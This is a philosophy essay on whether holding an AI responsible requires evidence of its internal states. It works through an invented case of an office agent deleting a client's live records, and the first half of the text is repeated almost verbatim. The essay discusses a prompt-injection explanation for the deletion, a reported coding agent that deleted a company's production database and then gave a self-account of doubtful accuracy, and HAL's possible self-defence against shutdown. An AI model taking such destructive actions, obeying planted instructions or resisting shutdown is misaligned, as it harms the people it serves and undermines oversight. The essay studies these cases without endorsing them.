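# Does Holding an AI Responsible Require Evidence of Its Internal States, or Is Behaviour Enough?

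## What blaming an AI would presuppose

A language model is a system that has learned from large amounts of text to produce more of it, and an AI agent is a program that lets such a model run commands, send messages and change files on somebody's behalf. When an agent does damage, people ask what it knew, what it was trying to do and whether anything excuses it, as they would about a person. Philosophers call beliefs, desires, intentions and similar states *attitudes*, and they disagree about what it takes to have one. Interpretivists hold that a system has a belief or an intention if attributing it is part of the best overall interpretation of how the system behaves and would behave. Representationalists think this is not enough, because some state inside the system must carry the content of the belief and play the right role in causing what the system does. Others reject the choice between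 these views, some because they think the law can assign responsibility without making it, and some because they think neither behaviour nor an internal state would be enough.

Whether we need evidence of an AI's internal states before blaming it depends partly on what blame requires and on which account of attitudes is correct.

### The deleted-records case

Take an invented case. A bookkeeping firm uses an AI agent for office chores, and a manager tells it to free up space on the server. The server holds a client's live records, and also a test copy that staff use for trying out new software. The agent issues one delete command, and the command hits the live records. The client loses three months of invoices. At least four explanations fit:

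1. The agent knew the records were live and went ahead, because deleting them was the quickest way to free up space.
2. It took the live records for the test copy.
3. An outsider had hidden an instruction to delete the records in a document that the agent read along the way, and the agent followed it. (Security researchers call this trick prompt injection.)
4. A fault in the software that passes file listings to the agent garbled the labels, so that the live records reached it under the test copy's name.

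The command and the loss are identical in all four cases, but if a human clerk had been in the agent's place, we would judge each case differently. A clerk who knew the command would cause the loss would be in serious trouble. One who mixed up two folders was perhaps careless, and how careless depends on how alike the folders looked. A clerk who obeyed a forged note from the boss is partly a victim of the forger, and no reasonable person would blame a clerk whose screen showed the wrong names. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* recounts that P. F. Strawson made the general point in 1962 that people resent an injury caused by malice in a way they would not resent the same injury caused by accident.

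People seem to judge machines this way too. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) found that when one party in a chain of events intended harm and another did not, participants put more of the blame on the one that did, whether it was a human or an AI and however far it was from the outcome. This finding describes how people judge once they know, or think they know, who intended what, but nobody at the bookkeeping firm knows that.

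### Four things called responsibility

"Responsible" covers at least four things here, and only some of them depend on attitudes.

Causing harm does not require any particular internal state. The agent's command destroyed the records, whichever explanation of its behaviour is correct. A small child can cause a fire, and someone who flips a switch with no reason to expect an explosion has still caused the explosion.

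Attitudes matter most in deciding whether something is blameworthy, meaning a fitting target of moral blame.

Legal liability depends on the rule in question. Criminal law usually, but not always, requires a guilty state of mind. *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009) gives the English offence of causing polluting matter to enter controlled water, which a person can commit without knowing what he was doing and without any reasonable way of finding out. The paper describes this as unjust. Liability to pay compensation is even less closely tied to blame. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, reviews earlier experiments in which people attributed blame and even culpable mental states to machines. In another experiment it reviews, respondents held both developers and users responsible for harm by machines but expected developers to pay more. So the party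 that people blame and the party they expect to pay can differ. The bookkeeping firm may well owe its client money whichever explanation is true.

Holding someone responsible can also mean expecting them to answer for what happened. If a neighbour tells you he smashed into your parked car, you expect him to explain even though you don't yet know whether to blame him. He may have swerved to miss a child, or his steering may have failed despite regular maintenance. *Legal and Moral Responsibility* uses this example to separate the demand for an answer from the blame that may follow. It argues that the demand is strict in moral life, meaning that people must answer even for harm they cause by innocent accident. We can therefore demand an answer before establishing anyone's attitudes, though a good answer to a question like "why did you delete those?" usually mentions what somebody believed and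 wanted.

Someone also has to be there to answer. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel et al., 2026) points out that an agent's victims can often see the harm but not the account that deployed the agent, while the company hosting the model has the logs but no efficient way to find the session that caused the harm. This is a problem for accountability, the practice of establishing what happened, who must answer for it and what must follow. On most views, blame has to wait until someone has settled what the AI believed, but accountability can begin before then.

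### The knowledge and control conditions

Most philosophers put two conditions on blame. The knowledge (or epistemic) condition requires that the agent was suitably aware of what it was doing, and the control condition requires that it had enough freedom or control in doing it. In *Responsibility without consciousness*, Lacey (2015) finds both conditions at the centre of H. L. A. Hart's philosophy of criminal law, as a capacity to understand the considerations that bear on an action and a capacity to direct one's own behaviour. Lacey traces the idea back to Aristotle.

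The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) gives an example similar to that of the bookkeeping firm. John presses a button on a wall, which starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks an arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, it seems wrong to blame him, just as it seems wrong to blame an agent that mistook the live records for a test copy. The entry lists four things John may have to be aware of: what he is doing, its moral significance, its consequences, and his alternatives. The office agent may likewise have to be aware that the command deletes live records, that doing so wrongs the client, that the client will lose its invoices, and that it could have freed up space another way or asked.

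Philosophers disagree about every item. On moral significance, some require a belief that the act is wrong, and others only a belief about the features that make it wrong, such as the harm to Mary. An AI might meet only the weaker requirement. On the kind of awareness, some say the belief must be conscious at the moment of acting. Others reply that a babysitter who forgets an infant's allergy and feeds her the wrong food still seems to be to blame. AI agents raise a version of this problem. An agent might read on Monday that a folder is live, then issue the command on Friday without using that fact in its computation, and it is unclear whether it knew the folder was live when it acted.

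Blame does not strictly require knowledge. Gideon Rosen imagines a man called Dorfman who wants to poison his wife and buys arsenic from a chemist notorious for selling sugar as arsenic. This time the arsenic is real, and she dies. Dorfman was not justified in trusting the chemist, so his belief that he had bought arsenic was true but was not knowledge. He is still just as much to blame. Blame does require a belief or something very like one, and a belief is an attitude, so the dispute about attitudes bears on the question of blame.

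Ignorance does not always excuse, either. An excuse removes or reduces blame for an act that is still wrong, and most writers agree that ignorance is a poor excuse when the person is to blame for being ignorant. If John never bothered to read a conspicuous warning sign above the button, he may be to blame for his ignorance, and therefore for what happened to Mary's arm.

In the most influential recent account of control, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza ask whether the act came from a psychological mechanism that is the agent's own and that responds to reasons. Hypnosis fails this test because the hypnotised person would do the same thing whatever reasons there were to stop. The planted instruction also raises a problem of control. An agent that followed the outsider's hidden line may have registered that the records were live, in which case the knowledge condition gives it no excuse.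 Any excuse lies in how the instruction took over. In the garbled listing, by contrast, the agent mistakes the live records for the test copy, as in the simple mix-up, except that the error entered before the text reached the model.

Some philosophers drop one or both conditions. Attributionists hold people responsible for whatever reflects their judgments about what counts, even when they lacked control. Those judgments are attitudes, so blaming an AI on this view still requires settling what its attitudes are. The forward-looking view of Moritz Schlick and J. J. C. Smart is a better candidate for an exception. For Smart, ascribing responsibility to an agent means judging that it would have held back if it had had a motive to. Something similar might be true of any system that penalties in training can correct. R. Jay Wallace objects that the view leaves out the backward-looking attitude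 toward the wrongdoer that blame involves, and critics have long noted that it could in exceptional cases justify blaming people known to be innocent. I think most people who are angry at an AI are doing something closer to what Wallace describes.

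## What blaming an AI would presuppose

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, a system that has learned from large amounts of text to produce more of it, can run commands, send messages and change files on someone's behalf. When an agent does damage, people ask the same questions they would ask about a person: what it knew, what it was trying to do, and whether anything excuses it. Philosophers call beliefs, desires, intentions and similar states *attitudes*, and they disagree about what it takes to have one. Interpretivists hold that a system has a belief or an intention if attributing it is part of the best overall interpretation of how the system behaves and would behave in other situations. Representationalists think this is not enough, because some state inside the system must also carry the content of the belief and play the right role in causing what the system does.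 Others reject the choice between these views, some because they think the law can assign responsibility without making it, and some because they think neither behaviour nor an internal state would be enough.

Whether anyone has to examine an AI's internal states before blaming it depends partly on which theory of attitudes is correct and partly on what blame requires.

### The deleted-records case

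Take an invented case. A bookkeeping firm uses an AI agent for office chores, and a manager tells it to free up space on the server. The server holds a client's live records, and also a test copy that staff use for trying out new software. The agent issues one delete command, and the command hits the live records. The client loses three months of invoices. At least four explanations fit:

1. The agent knew the records were live and went ahead, because deleting them was the quickest way to free up space.
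2. It took the live records for the test copy.
3. An outsider had hidden an instruction to delete the records in a document that the agent read along the way, and the agent followed it. (Security researchers call this trick prompt injection.)
4. A fault in the software that passes file listings to the agent garbled the labels, so that the live records reached it under the test copy's name.

The command and the loss are identical in all four cases, but we would judge a human clerk in the agent's place differently in each. A clerk who knowingly caused the loss would be in serious trouble. One who mixed up two folders was perhaps careless, and how careless depends on how alike the folders looked. A clerk who obeyed a forged note from the boss is partly the forger's victim, and no sensible person would blame a clerk whose screen showed the wrong names. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's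 *Moral Responsibility* recounts, P. F. Strawson made the general point in 1962 that people resent an injury caused by malice in a way they would not resent the same injury caused by accident.

People seem to judge machines this way too. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports experiments in which, when one party in a chain of events did not intend harm, participants put more of the blame on the party that did. It made no difference whether that party was a human or an AI, or how far it was from the outcome. The finding describes how people judge once they know, or think they know, who intended what, but nobody at the bookkeeping firm knows that.

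### Four things called responsibility

"Responsible" covers at least four things here, and only some of them depend on attitudes.

Something can cause harm without meeting the conditions for blame. The agent's command destroyed the records, whichever explanation of its behaviour is correct. A small child can cause a fire, and someone who flips a switch with no reason to expect an explosion can still cause one.

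Attitudes matter most to whether an agent is blameworthy, meaning a fitting target of moral blame. The conditions for blameworthiness are discussed below.

Legal liability depends on the rule in question. Criminal law usually requires a guilty state of mind, but not always. *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009) gives the example of the English offence of causing polluting matter to enter controlled water, which a person can commit even if he did not know what he was doing and had no reasonable way of finding out. The paper criticises this as unjust. Liability to pay compensation is even less closely tied to blame. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, reviews earlier experiments in which people attributed blame and even culpable mental states to machines. It also reviews one in which respondents held both developers and users responsible for harm by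 machines but expected developers to pay more. So the party that people blame and the party they expect to pay can differ. The bookkeeping firm may well owe its client money whichever explanation is true.

Being responsible can also mean having to answer for what happened. If you find your parked car smashed and a neighbour tells you he drove into it, you expect him to explain, even though you don't yet know whether to blame him. He may have swerved to miss a child, or his steering may have failed despite regular maintenance. *Legal and Moral Responsibility* uses a similar example to separate the demand for an answer from the blame that may follow. It argues that in moral life the demand is typically strict, meaning that people must answer even for harm they cause by innocent accident. The demand therefore doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes, but the answer usually refers to them, because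 a good reply to "why did you delete those?" mentions what somebody believed and wanted.

Blame also presupposes someone who can reply to it. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Owns This Agent?* that an agent's victims can often see the harm but not the account that deployed the agent, while the company that hosts the model has the logs but no efficient way to find the session that did the damage. This is a problem for accountability, the practice of establishing what happened, who must answer for it and what must happen as a result. On most views, blaming an AI requires first settling what it believed, but accountability can begin before that.

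### The knowledge and control conditions

Most philosophers put two conditions on blame. The knowledge (or epistemic) condition requires that the agent was suitably aware of what it was doing, and the control condition requires that it had enough freedom or control in doing it. In *Responsibility without consciousness*, Lacey (2015) finds both conditions at the core of H. L. A. Hart's work on punishment, where they appear as the capacity to understand the considerations that bear on an action and the capacity to direct one's own behaviour. Lacey traces the idea back to Aristotle.

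The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) gives an example similar to the bookkeeping firm case. John presses a button on a wall. The button starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks an arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, it seems wrong to blame him, just as it seems wrong to blame an agent that mistook the live records for a test copy. The entry lists four things John may have to be aware of to be blameworthy: what he is doing, its moral significance, its consequences, and the alternatives open to him. The office agent may likewise have to be aware that its command deletes live records, that doing so wrongs the client, that the client will lose its invoices, and that it could have freed up space another way or asked.

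Philosophers disagree about these requirements. Some say a blameworthy agent must believe that the act is wrong, while others require only a belief about the features that make it wrong, such as the harm to Mary. An AI might meet the second requirement but not the first. Philosophers also disagree about whether the belief must be conscious at the moment of acting. Those who say it need not be cite a babysitter who forgets that an infant has an allergy, feeds her the wrong food, and still seems to be to blame. A similar problem arises if an AI agent reads on Monday that a folder is live and issues the command on Friday without its computation drawing on that fact. It is unclear whether the agent knew the folder was live when it issued the command.

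Many philosophers think blame does not strictly require knowledge. Gideon Rosen imagines a man called Dorfman who wants to poison his wife and buys arsenic from a chemist notorious for selling sugar as arsenic. This time the arsenic is real, and she dies. Dorfman had no good reason to trust the chemist, so his belief that he had bought arsenic was true but was not knowledge, and he is no less to blame for that. The condition requires a belief or something very like one, and a belief is an attitude, so the dispute about attitudes bears on the question of blame.

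Ignorance does not always excuse, either. An excuse removes or reduces blame for an act that remains wrong, and most writers agree that culpable ignorance is a poor excuse. If John never bothered to read a conspicuous warning sign above the button, he may be to blame for his ignorance, and therefore for the harm to Mary's arm.

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza give the most influential account of its kind on control. They ask whether the act came from a psychological mechanism that is the agent's own and that responds to reasons. A hypnotised person fails this test because they would do the same thing whatever reasons there were to stop. The planted instruction also raises a question of control. An agent that followed the outsider's hidden line may have registered that the records were live, in which case ignorance doesn't excuse it, and any excuse lies in how the instruction took over.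 With the garbled listing, the agent mistakes the live records for the test copy, as in the simple mix-up, but the error entered before the text reached the model.

Some philosophers drop one or both conditions. Attributionists hold people responsible for whatever reflects their judgments about what matters, even where they lacked control. Blaming an AI on this view would still require settling what its attitudes are, because those judgments are attitudes. The forward-looking view of Moritz Schlick and J. J. C. Smart is a better candidate for an exception. For Smart, ascribing responsibility to an agent means supposing that it would have refrained if it had had a motive to. Something similar might be true of any system that penalties in training can correct. R. Jay Wallace objects that such a view leaves out the attitude in blame, which is directed at the wrongdoer for a past wrong. Anger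 at an AI over the lost invoices seems closer to that attitude than to a plan for retraining.

Both conditions also presuppose that the target is the kind of thing one can blame. Very young children are not, and whether an AI could be is a separate question.

Criminal law grades the mental element of a crime, or *mens rea*, more finely. The *Model Penal Code*, a model statute for US states, has four grades.

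| Grade | What the Code requires, for a harmful result | A clerk deletes a client's records |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The result is the person's conscious object | because he wants the client to lose them |
| Knowledge | The person is aware that the result is practically certain | to free up space, sure that the client will lose them |
| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk | suspecting that they are the live set, and not checking |
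| Negligence | The person should be aware of such a risk and is not | without wondering which set they are, though the label is on the screen |

An agent that knew the records were live and wanted only the space would have acted knowingly but not purposely. A mix-up could be reckless, negligent or neither. Negligence seems the easiest grade to apply to machines, since it depends on what the person failed to notice. *Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents* (2025) similarly distinguishes two models for allocating responsibility. One requires a free choice and actual knowledge of the facts, while the other requires only that the party caused the damage and should have understood and avoided its reasonably foreseeable consequences. But the Code measures even negligence against "the circumstances known to him", so what the person knew still matters. One legal workaround, proposed in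 *Operational Agency* (2026), is to treat an AI's goal-directedness as a proxy for a guilty mind.

### Kinds of evidence

The bookkeeping firm can see which commands the agent ran, in what order, and which files it opened first. If the firm also kept a copy of everything that reached the model, any hidden instruction or garbled listing will probably turn up there, although finding a hidden instruction does not prove that the agent acted on it. The firm will find it harder to tell a knowing deletion from a mix-up.

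The firm can also rerun the situation with one thing changed, which nobody can do with a human clerk. It can remove the hidden line, or label the folder clearly as live. If the agent deletes the records just as readily under the new label, the mix-up becomes a less likely explanation. One rerun is weak evidence, because the same model can act differently on the same input.

The firm can then ask the agent for an explanation. For example, on April 24, 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, a coding agent running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* reports that the agent had been working in a staging environment, a separate area for testing, and had hit a problem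 with credentials. When the company's engineers confronted it, the agent wrote that it had assumed the deletion would affect only staging: "I guessed instead of verifying". Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) calls this a confession, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because a language model responding to an angry question can write a plausible account of an error whether or not that account describes what produced the command. The accounts also disagree about the task. Business Today reports that the agent misread a command to clean up unused resources, while the agent wrote that nobody had asked for a deletion.

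Many models also write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they act or answer, so it cannot be a story made up to fit a known outcome. Actions, reruns and self-reports are behavioural evidence, but people disagree about whether a chain of thought shows the model's internal states or is just more behaviour.

Internal evidence comes from the model's weights, activations and computations. Activations are the numbers each layer of a model computes as it processes text, and interpretability researchers examine them to try to explain what the model does. One of their tools is the probe, a simple classifier. For the deleted records, researchers would collect activations from many runs in which the folder was live and many in which it was a test copy, train a probe to tell the two apart, and apply it to the activations from just before the deletion. A positive result suggests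 that the activations contained the information that the records were live, but it does not show that the agent used that information. To test whether it did, researchers can try steering, which means changing the activations during a run, for example towards the pattern that goes with test copies, and seeing whether the agent behaves differently.

Another possible source of evidence is training history, the data and rewards that developers used to shape the system. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) suggests that an agent could plausibly count as desiring an outcome if developers directly rewarded it for that outcome above others. If the agent had been rewarded for freeing disk space and never penalised for losing data, it would be easier to believe that the deletion was knowing. But the client wants to know about one afternoon, and training history is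 evidence only of what the system tends to do.

### What makes an attribution true, and what justifies it

The question of how the firm could tell that the agent knew is about evidence. People often confuse it with the question of what the agent's knowledge would consist in.

A doctor can diagnose a bacterial infection from a fever and a cough, but the diagnosis is true only if the patient has the bacteria. Watching someone swim is also evidence that she is a good swimmer, but being a good swimmer means swimming well, reliably and in all sorts of water, so nobody would withdraw that judgment after scanning her muscles.

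Even for humans, whether someone is blameworthy is a separate question from whether others can tell. Rosen holds that all blame traces back to someone who acted against their own conscious judgment of what was right. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility*, he thinks "the opacity of the mind" makes such cases extremely hard to identify. He concludes that people can rarely tell who is blameworthy, though many people might be. For machines, *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) measures intention by checking whether the probability that an agent brings about an outcome is close to the maximum possible. Because the method does not model the agent's internal beliefs, the paper claims only that an agent "shows evidence of intending something", without settling what that is evidence of.

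A definition of intention won't settle the disagreement between interpretivists and representationalists. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* applies the legal philosopher Antony Duff's definition to learning agents. On this definition, an agent intends an outcome when it wants the outcome, believes that the act might bring it about, and acts because of that belief. Both sides can accept this and still disagree about what makes these conditions true of a system, above all what makes it true that the system acts because of a belief.

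For an interpretivist, whether the agent mistook the live records for the test copy depends on the whole pattern of what it did and what it would have done if the labels or instructions had been different. Internal findings can still be clues to that pattern when the reruns are few or unclear. For a representationalist, the agent made this mistake only if something inside it carried the content "this is the test copy" and helped to cause the command. Behaviour can be very good evidence of that, and with human clerks it is nearly all the evidence we have. So a representationalist may be willing to blame the agent on behaviour alone, and an interpretivist may ask for a probe. The two reach different verdicts when a full behavioural record points to a mix-up but researchers find nothing inside the agent that corresponds to the mistaken belief. The interpretivist still thinks the agent made the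 mistake, while the representationalist thinks it did not and that the firm still has no explanation for its missing records.

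## The view that behaviour settles what an AI believed and intended

An interpretivist could hold that the office agent believed "this is the test copy" even if nothing inside it corresponded to that belief. This sounds odd because most people think of beliefs as things in the head. But people attributed beliefs to one another, often successfully, for thousands of years before anyone knew what brains do. Interpretivists think those people were tracking a pattern in behaviour.

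### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett, the philosopher most closely associated with the view, distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. As the London Review of Books' *Dennett's Ark* explains, people take a "physical stance" towards the weather, which they expect to obey the laws of physics, and a "design stance" towards a computer, which they expect to do what its makers designed it to do. In the third, the intentional stance, they treat something as a rational agent with beliefs and goals, and predict that it will do what makes sense given both. Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971) is an early statement of the idea. He later made the stronger claim that anything whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and extensively really does have beliefs.

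Under this strategy, the interpreter first decides to treat the system as rational. She then works out what it ought to believe, starting with the truths that its experience has made available and its interests make relevant. Next, she works out what it ought to want. Finally, she predicts that it will act to get what it wants, given what it believes.

If the office agent opened a listing that labelled the folder "live", an interpreter should assume by default that it believed the folder was live. Dennett thought that a false belief needs a special explanation of how the system acquired it. Two folders with nearly identical names would be one such explanation. If the firm can't find one, an interpreter should lean towards the less flattering conclusion that the agent knew the folder was live.

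### Interpreting a stranger from scratch

Donald Davidson and David Lewis asked how an interpreter could understand a person if she started with no knowledge of his mind or language. Davidson called this radical interpretation. His interpreter can observe which sentences the person accepts as true, and in what circumstances. Whether the person accepts a sentence depends on two unknowns, what it means and what he believes. A man who says "Es regnet" on a dry day may mean something other than "it is raining", or he may be wrong about the weather.

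Davidson's solution was the principle of charity. The interpreter assumes that the stranger is right about most plain matters, uses that assumption to work out what his sentences mean, and then identifies his errors. Davidson argued that if most of someone's beliefs were false, nothing would determine what they were about, so an interpreter can recognise a mistake only against a background of true beliefs. To say that the office agent mistook the live records for the test copy, the firm must already suppose that the agent understood what a folder is, what deleting does, and that test copies are expendable. An agent that issued delete commands at random would not have been mistaken about the records, because it would have had no beliefs about them.

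Lewis imagined an interpreter who has every physical fact about a man called Karl and must work out what Karl believes, wants and means. She may therefore use facts about what is inside Karl. But the beliefs and desires she attributes to him must give him good reasons for what he does, and must be ones that a person with his history and evidence ought to have. This version of charity allows for error where the evidence misleads. If the file listing reached the model with the labels garbled, the interpreter should readily attribute the false belief, since any sensible reader of that listing would have formed it. A mix-up is harder to establish if the listing was accurate.

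### What the agent would have done

Critics sometimes equate interpretivism with behaviourism. Crude behaviourism tries to translate each belief, taken alone, into a set of movements. This fails because how a person acts on a belief depends on what else she believes and wants. For example, someone who thinks it is raining takes an umbrella only if she wants to stay dry.

Interpretivists attribute beliefs and desires together. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, quote Robert Stalnaker's account, in which neither can be defined without the other. To want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's other beliefs were true.

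Both definitions also depend on what the agent would do in other circumstances. Two office agents could have identical logs even though one would have stopped if the folder's name had ended in "LIVE – DO NOT DELETE" and the other would have deleted it anyway. An interpretivist can hold that only the second was indifferent to the client's records. Rerunning the agents with the folder renamed can reveal this difference, which makes interpretivism easier to apply to machines than to people, who can't be rerun.

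In practice, though, behaviour may not be enough to predict the cases that nobody reruns. A commenter in the Alignment Forum discussion *There's no observer-independent fact of the matter about whether a system "is" an agent* suggests requiring an intentional description to hold in unfamiliar situations as well as observed ones, and adds that such a description would have to match the system's causal workings as closely as possible. An interpretivist can take this as advice about method. Looking inside the agent may be the best way to find out what it would do, but what it would do still settles what it believes.

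### Why a pattern is more than a convenient fiction

Someone could accept all this and still think beliefs are a useful fiction, as when we say that a car doesn't want to start. Dennett replied in "True Believers" with a story about Martians who can predict every movement on Earth from physics alone and have never thought of anyone as having beliefs. An Earthling hears a woman on the phone to her husband, who is bringing his boss home to dinner and will pick up some wine. The Earthling predicts that a car will arrive within the hour carrying two people and a bottle. A Martian can make the same prediction only by calculating an enormous number of physical interactions, and the Earthling's success looks to him like a miracle.

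In a passage of the paper quoted in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, Dennett writes that such patterns impose themselves on human affairs "not quite inexorably but with great vigor". The husband could take another road or buy the wine at a different shop, and the car would still arrive. Despite their knowledge of physics, the Martians are missing something about the world because they don't see these patterns.

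Dennett gave a more exact test in "Real Patterns" (1991). A pattern exists in some data if some description of the data is more efficient than listing them item by item, even if nobody has found that description. A string that repeats "01" five hundred times has such a description, but a random string of the same length almost certainly doesn't. The description can contain errors, as long as it is still more efficient than the full list after the exceptions are added.

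Suppose the office agent has issued four hundred commands over a month. An interpreter might sum up nearly all of them, and predict the next fifty, by saying that the agent is trying to free up space and takes any folder with "old" in the name for rubbish. An interpreter who offered a different summary could be wrong, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the agent's beliefs and aims are fictions. Dennett compared beliefs to centres of gravity. Nobody can find a lorry's centre of gravity by taking the lorry apart, but the lorry will tip over on a bend if its centre of gravity is too high.

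### When interpretations tie

A single act always fits many combinations of belief and desire. An agent that cared about the client's records but mistook them for the test copy could have issued the delete command, and so could one that knew what they were and didn't care. Observing more of the agent's behaviour usually distinguishes these two cases, but some rival interpretations may still fit everything it does.

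Davidson thought the remaining indeterminacy was mostly harmless, like the choice between Fahrenheit and Celsius, which give different numbers for the same temperature. Lewis thought that if two very different interpretations of Karl ever satisfied every constraint perfectly, philosophers must have missed a constraint. Dennett accepted that two interpreters might see different patterns in the same behaviour, each tolerating a different set of errors, and that there might be no further fact about which of them was right.

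If a knowing deletion and a mix-up were tied in this way, then on Dennett's view there would be no fact about whether the agent knew. Blaming it for a knowing deletion would then be unjustified, however much more evidence the firm collected. A perfect tie seems unlikely, because relabelling the folder would usually break it.

The more realistic worry is that the agent behaves inconsistently. Suppose it deletes a clearly labelled live folder in four reruns out of ten. If it didn't care about live records, we would expect close to ten deletions, and if it took care not to delete them, close to none. An interpreter could say that the agent cares a little, or only sometimes, but looser descriptions predict less, and at some point there is no pattern left for a description to get right.

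### Thermostats

A thermostat closes a switch when the room drops below 65 degrees. We can predict this behaviour very well by saying that it wants the room at 65 and thinks the room is colder than that. If successful prediction is enough for having beliefs, then thermostats have beliefs, and many people take this as a refutation of this view. Dennett largely accepted that thermostats have beliefs. He thought that thermostats and people differ in degree, with no sharp point at which real belief begins.

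Other interpretivists set stricter conditions for attributing beliefs and desires. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a "unity condition". An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many different sensory inputs, and no single chemical explanation covers exactly those cases. Only the explanation that it wants food unites them. We don't need to attribute beliefs to a thermostat, because one mechanism explains everything it does.

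Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, similarly hold that attitudes explain behaviour well when they give a much simpler explanation that still predicts accurately across a wide range of possible circumstances. A desire to reach the ground is a poor explanation of why an apple falls, because gravity is at least as simple an explanation and predicts better. But when someone buys a coffee, describing her cells would be vastly more complicated than saying that she wants one, and little more accurate. Davidson was stricter, and held that only a creature that can interpret the speech of others has beliefs.

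A language-model agent seems to pass the first two tests. It might free up space by deleting files, compressing them, moving them to another disk or asking the manager what can go, and no short account of its arithmetic covers just those cases. (Critics also imagine machines that would pass by looking up every response in a gigantic table, which are harder to dismiss than thermostats.)

### What Dennett required of HAL

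Someone can accept that a machine has beliefs without having to blame it for what it does. In *When Hal Kills, Who's to Blame?*, Dennett (1997) asked what blame requires besides beliefs. The essay, republished in 2020 as *Did HAL Commit Murder?*, is about HAL 9000, the ship's computer that kills four astronauts in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

Dennett opens with a malfunctioning robotic arm that killed a repairman at a Japanese factory in 1981, then turns to IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a game in 1996. He calls Deep Blue an intentional system because attributing beliefs, desires and rationality to it explains and predicts its moves. He asks whether these skeletal beliefs and desires are enough for *mens rea* and answers "Not quite". He argues that *mens rea* doesn't require emotion, since courts convict cold-blooded murderers, and he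 thinks the fictional and supposedly emotionless Spock could have it too.

The first thing Deep Blue lacks is higher-order intentionality, meaning beliefs and desires about its own beliefs and desires. Dennett calls this a necessary precondition for moral responsibility. Deep Blue monitors itself a little, since it never searches the same branch of a game twice, but its designers fixed that policy and the machine can't revise it. It also can't notice, criticise and change a bad habit in its own play. HAL apparently can, since he remarks that he has never seen anything quite like a certain fault before and that he can't rid himself of a suspicion about the mission.

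A responsible machine would also need to know enough about the world to have some understanding of the human condition. Dennett doesn't require much understanding, arguing that people hold plenty of obtuse human beings responsible. The machine must also be able to be "moved by reasons", so that new evidence and argument can change what it does. Dennett uses this condition to decide when training becomes brainwashing, which would reduce HAL's responsibility.

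Dennett then considers HAL's possible defences. A breakdown resembling insanity would diminish HAL's responsibility, whether it came from a blown fuse or the stresses of the mission. HAL might also plead self-defence, because the crew were planning to disconnect him. Disconnection would only have put him in a reversible coma, but he may not have understood this, and Dennett suggests that HAL's trainers might be to blame for not telling him.

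None of this requires finding a particular belief in HAL's circuits. Nearly all the capacities Dennett describes show up in behaviour, though an engineer would look inside the machine for a blown fuse.

By these standards, fluent talk about oneself isn't enough. After deleting PocketOS's database, the coding agent wrote that it had guessed instead of verifying, which appears to express a belief about its own belief. An interpretivist would ask whether such remarks affect what the agent does next. If it keeps guessing a few steps later in the same session, the confession is poor evidence of the self-monitoring that Dennett had in mind.

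### Applying the view to language models

Lederman and Mahowald ask whether language models have attitudes such as beliefs. They start from an opposing view they call bibliotechnism, which holds that a model is a cultural technology like a library or a photocopier that passes on human knowledge and has no beliefs of its own. On this view, a model's words have meaning only because of how people have used them, just as "Shakespeare" on a photocopied page refers to the poet because the author of the original used the name that way.

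Lederman and Mahowald argue that bibliotechnism can explain even sentences that nobody has written before, but has difficulty explaining new names for things. They asked GPT-4, then a leading model, to pick a historical person, invent an unrelated name for them, and give true facts under that name. The model described "Marion Starlight", who was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but very probably nobody had used it for him in the training data, so the model can't have copied the reference from there. In a second, harder test, the model would draw a new picture out of keyboard characters, name its parts, and then describe the picture using those names. No earlier text could have referred to those parts, because the picture would not have existed.

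A defender of bibliotechnism could look elsewhere for a human whose intentions give the name its reference. The people who rated the model's answers during training are one candidate, but Lederman and Mahowald expect that models without such training could also do the task. The user who wrote the prompt is another, but if a random text generator had produced the same prompt by chance, "Marion Starlight" would apparently still refer to Robespierre. Lederman and Mahowald think the reader is the most promising candidate, but a reader can also make sense of a sentence that the wind happens to trace in sand, even though it means nothing.

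The simpler explanation, Lederman and Mahowald suggest, is that the model intends the name "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. This explanation also predicts how the model would answer further questions about Marion Starlight. For an interpretivist, a good explanation that attributes an intention to the model is direct evidence that the model has it. Lederman and Mahowald add that anyone who thinks interpretivism might be true should become somewhat more confident that models have attitudes.

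The argument depends on models being able to do these tasks reliably, which the paper doesn't test, and intending to use a name in a certain way is very different from intending to harm a client. But if the argument holds for names, the same reasoning applies to an agent that picks out a folder and acts on it over twenty steps.

Goldstein and Levinstein are less sure that current evidence meets the interpretivist standard. They worry, among other things, that a model that only produces text may not do enough to count as acting on beliefs and desires. They reply that some models control robot limbs, that much human action also consists of text, and that models in bargaining games have adjusted their offers after playing the other role. The worry is weaker now that models run commands on company servers.

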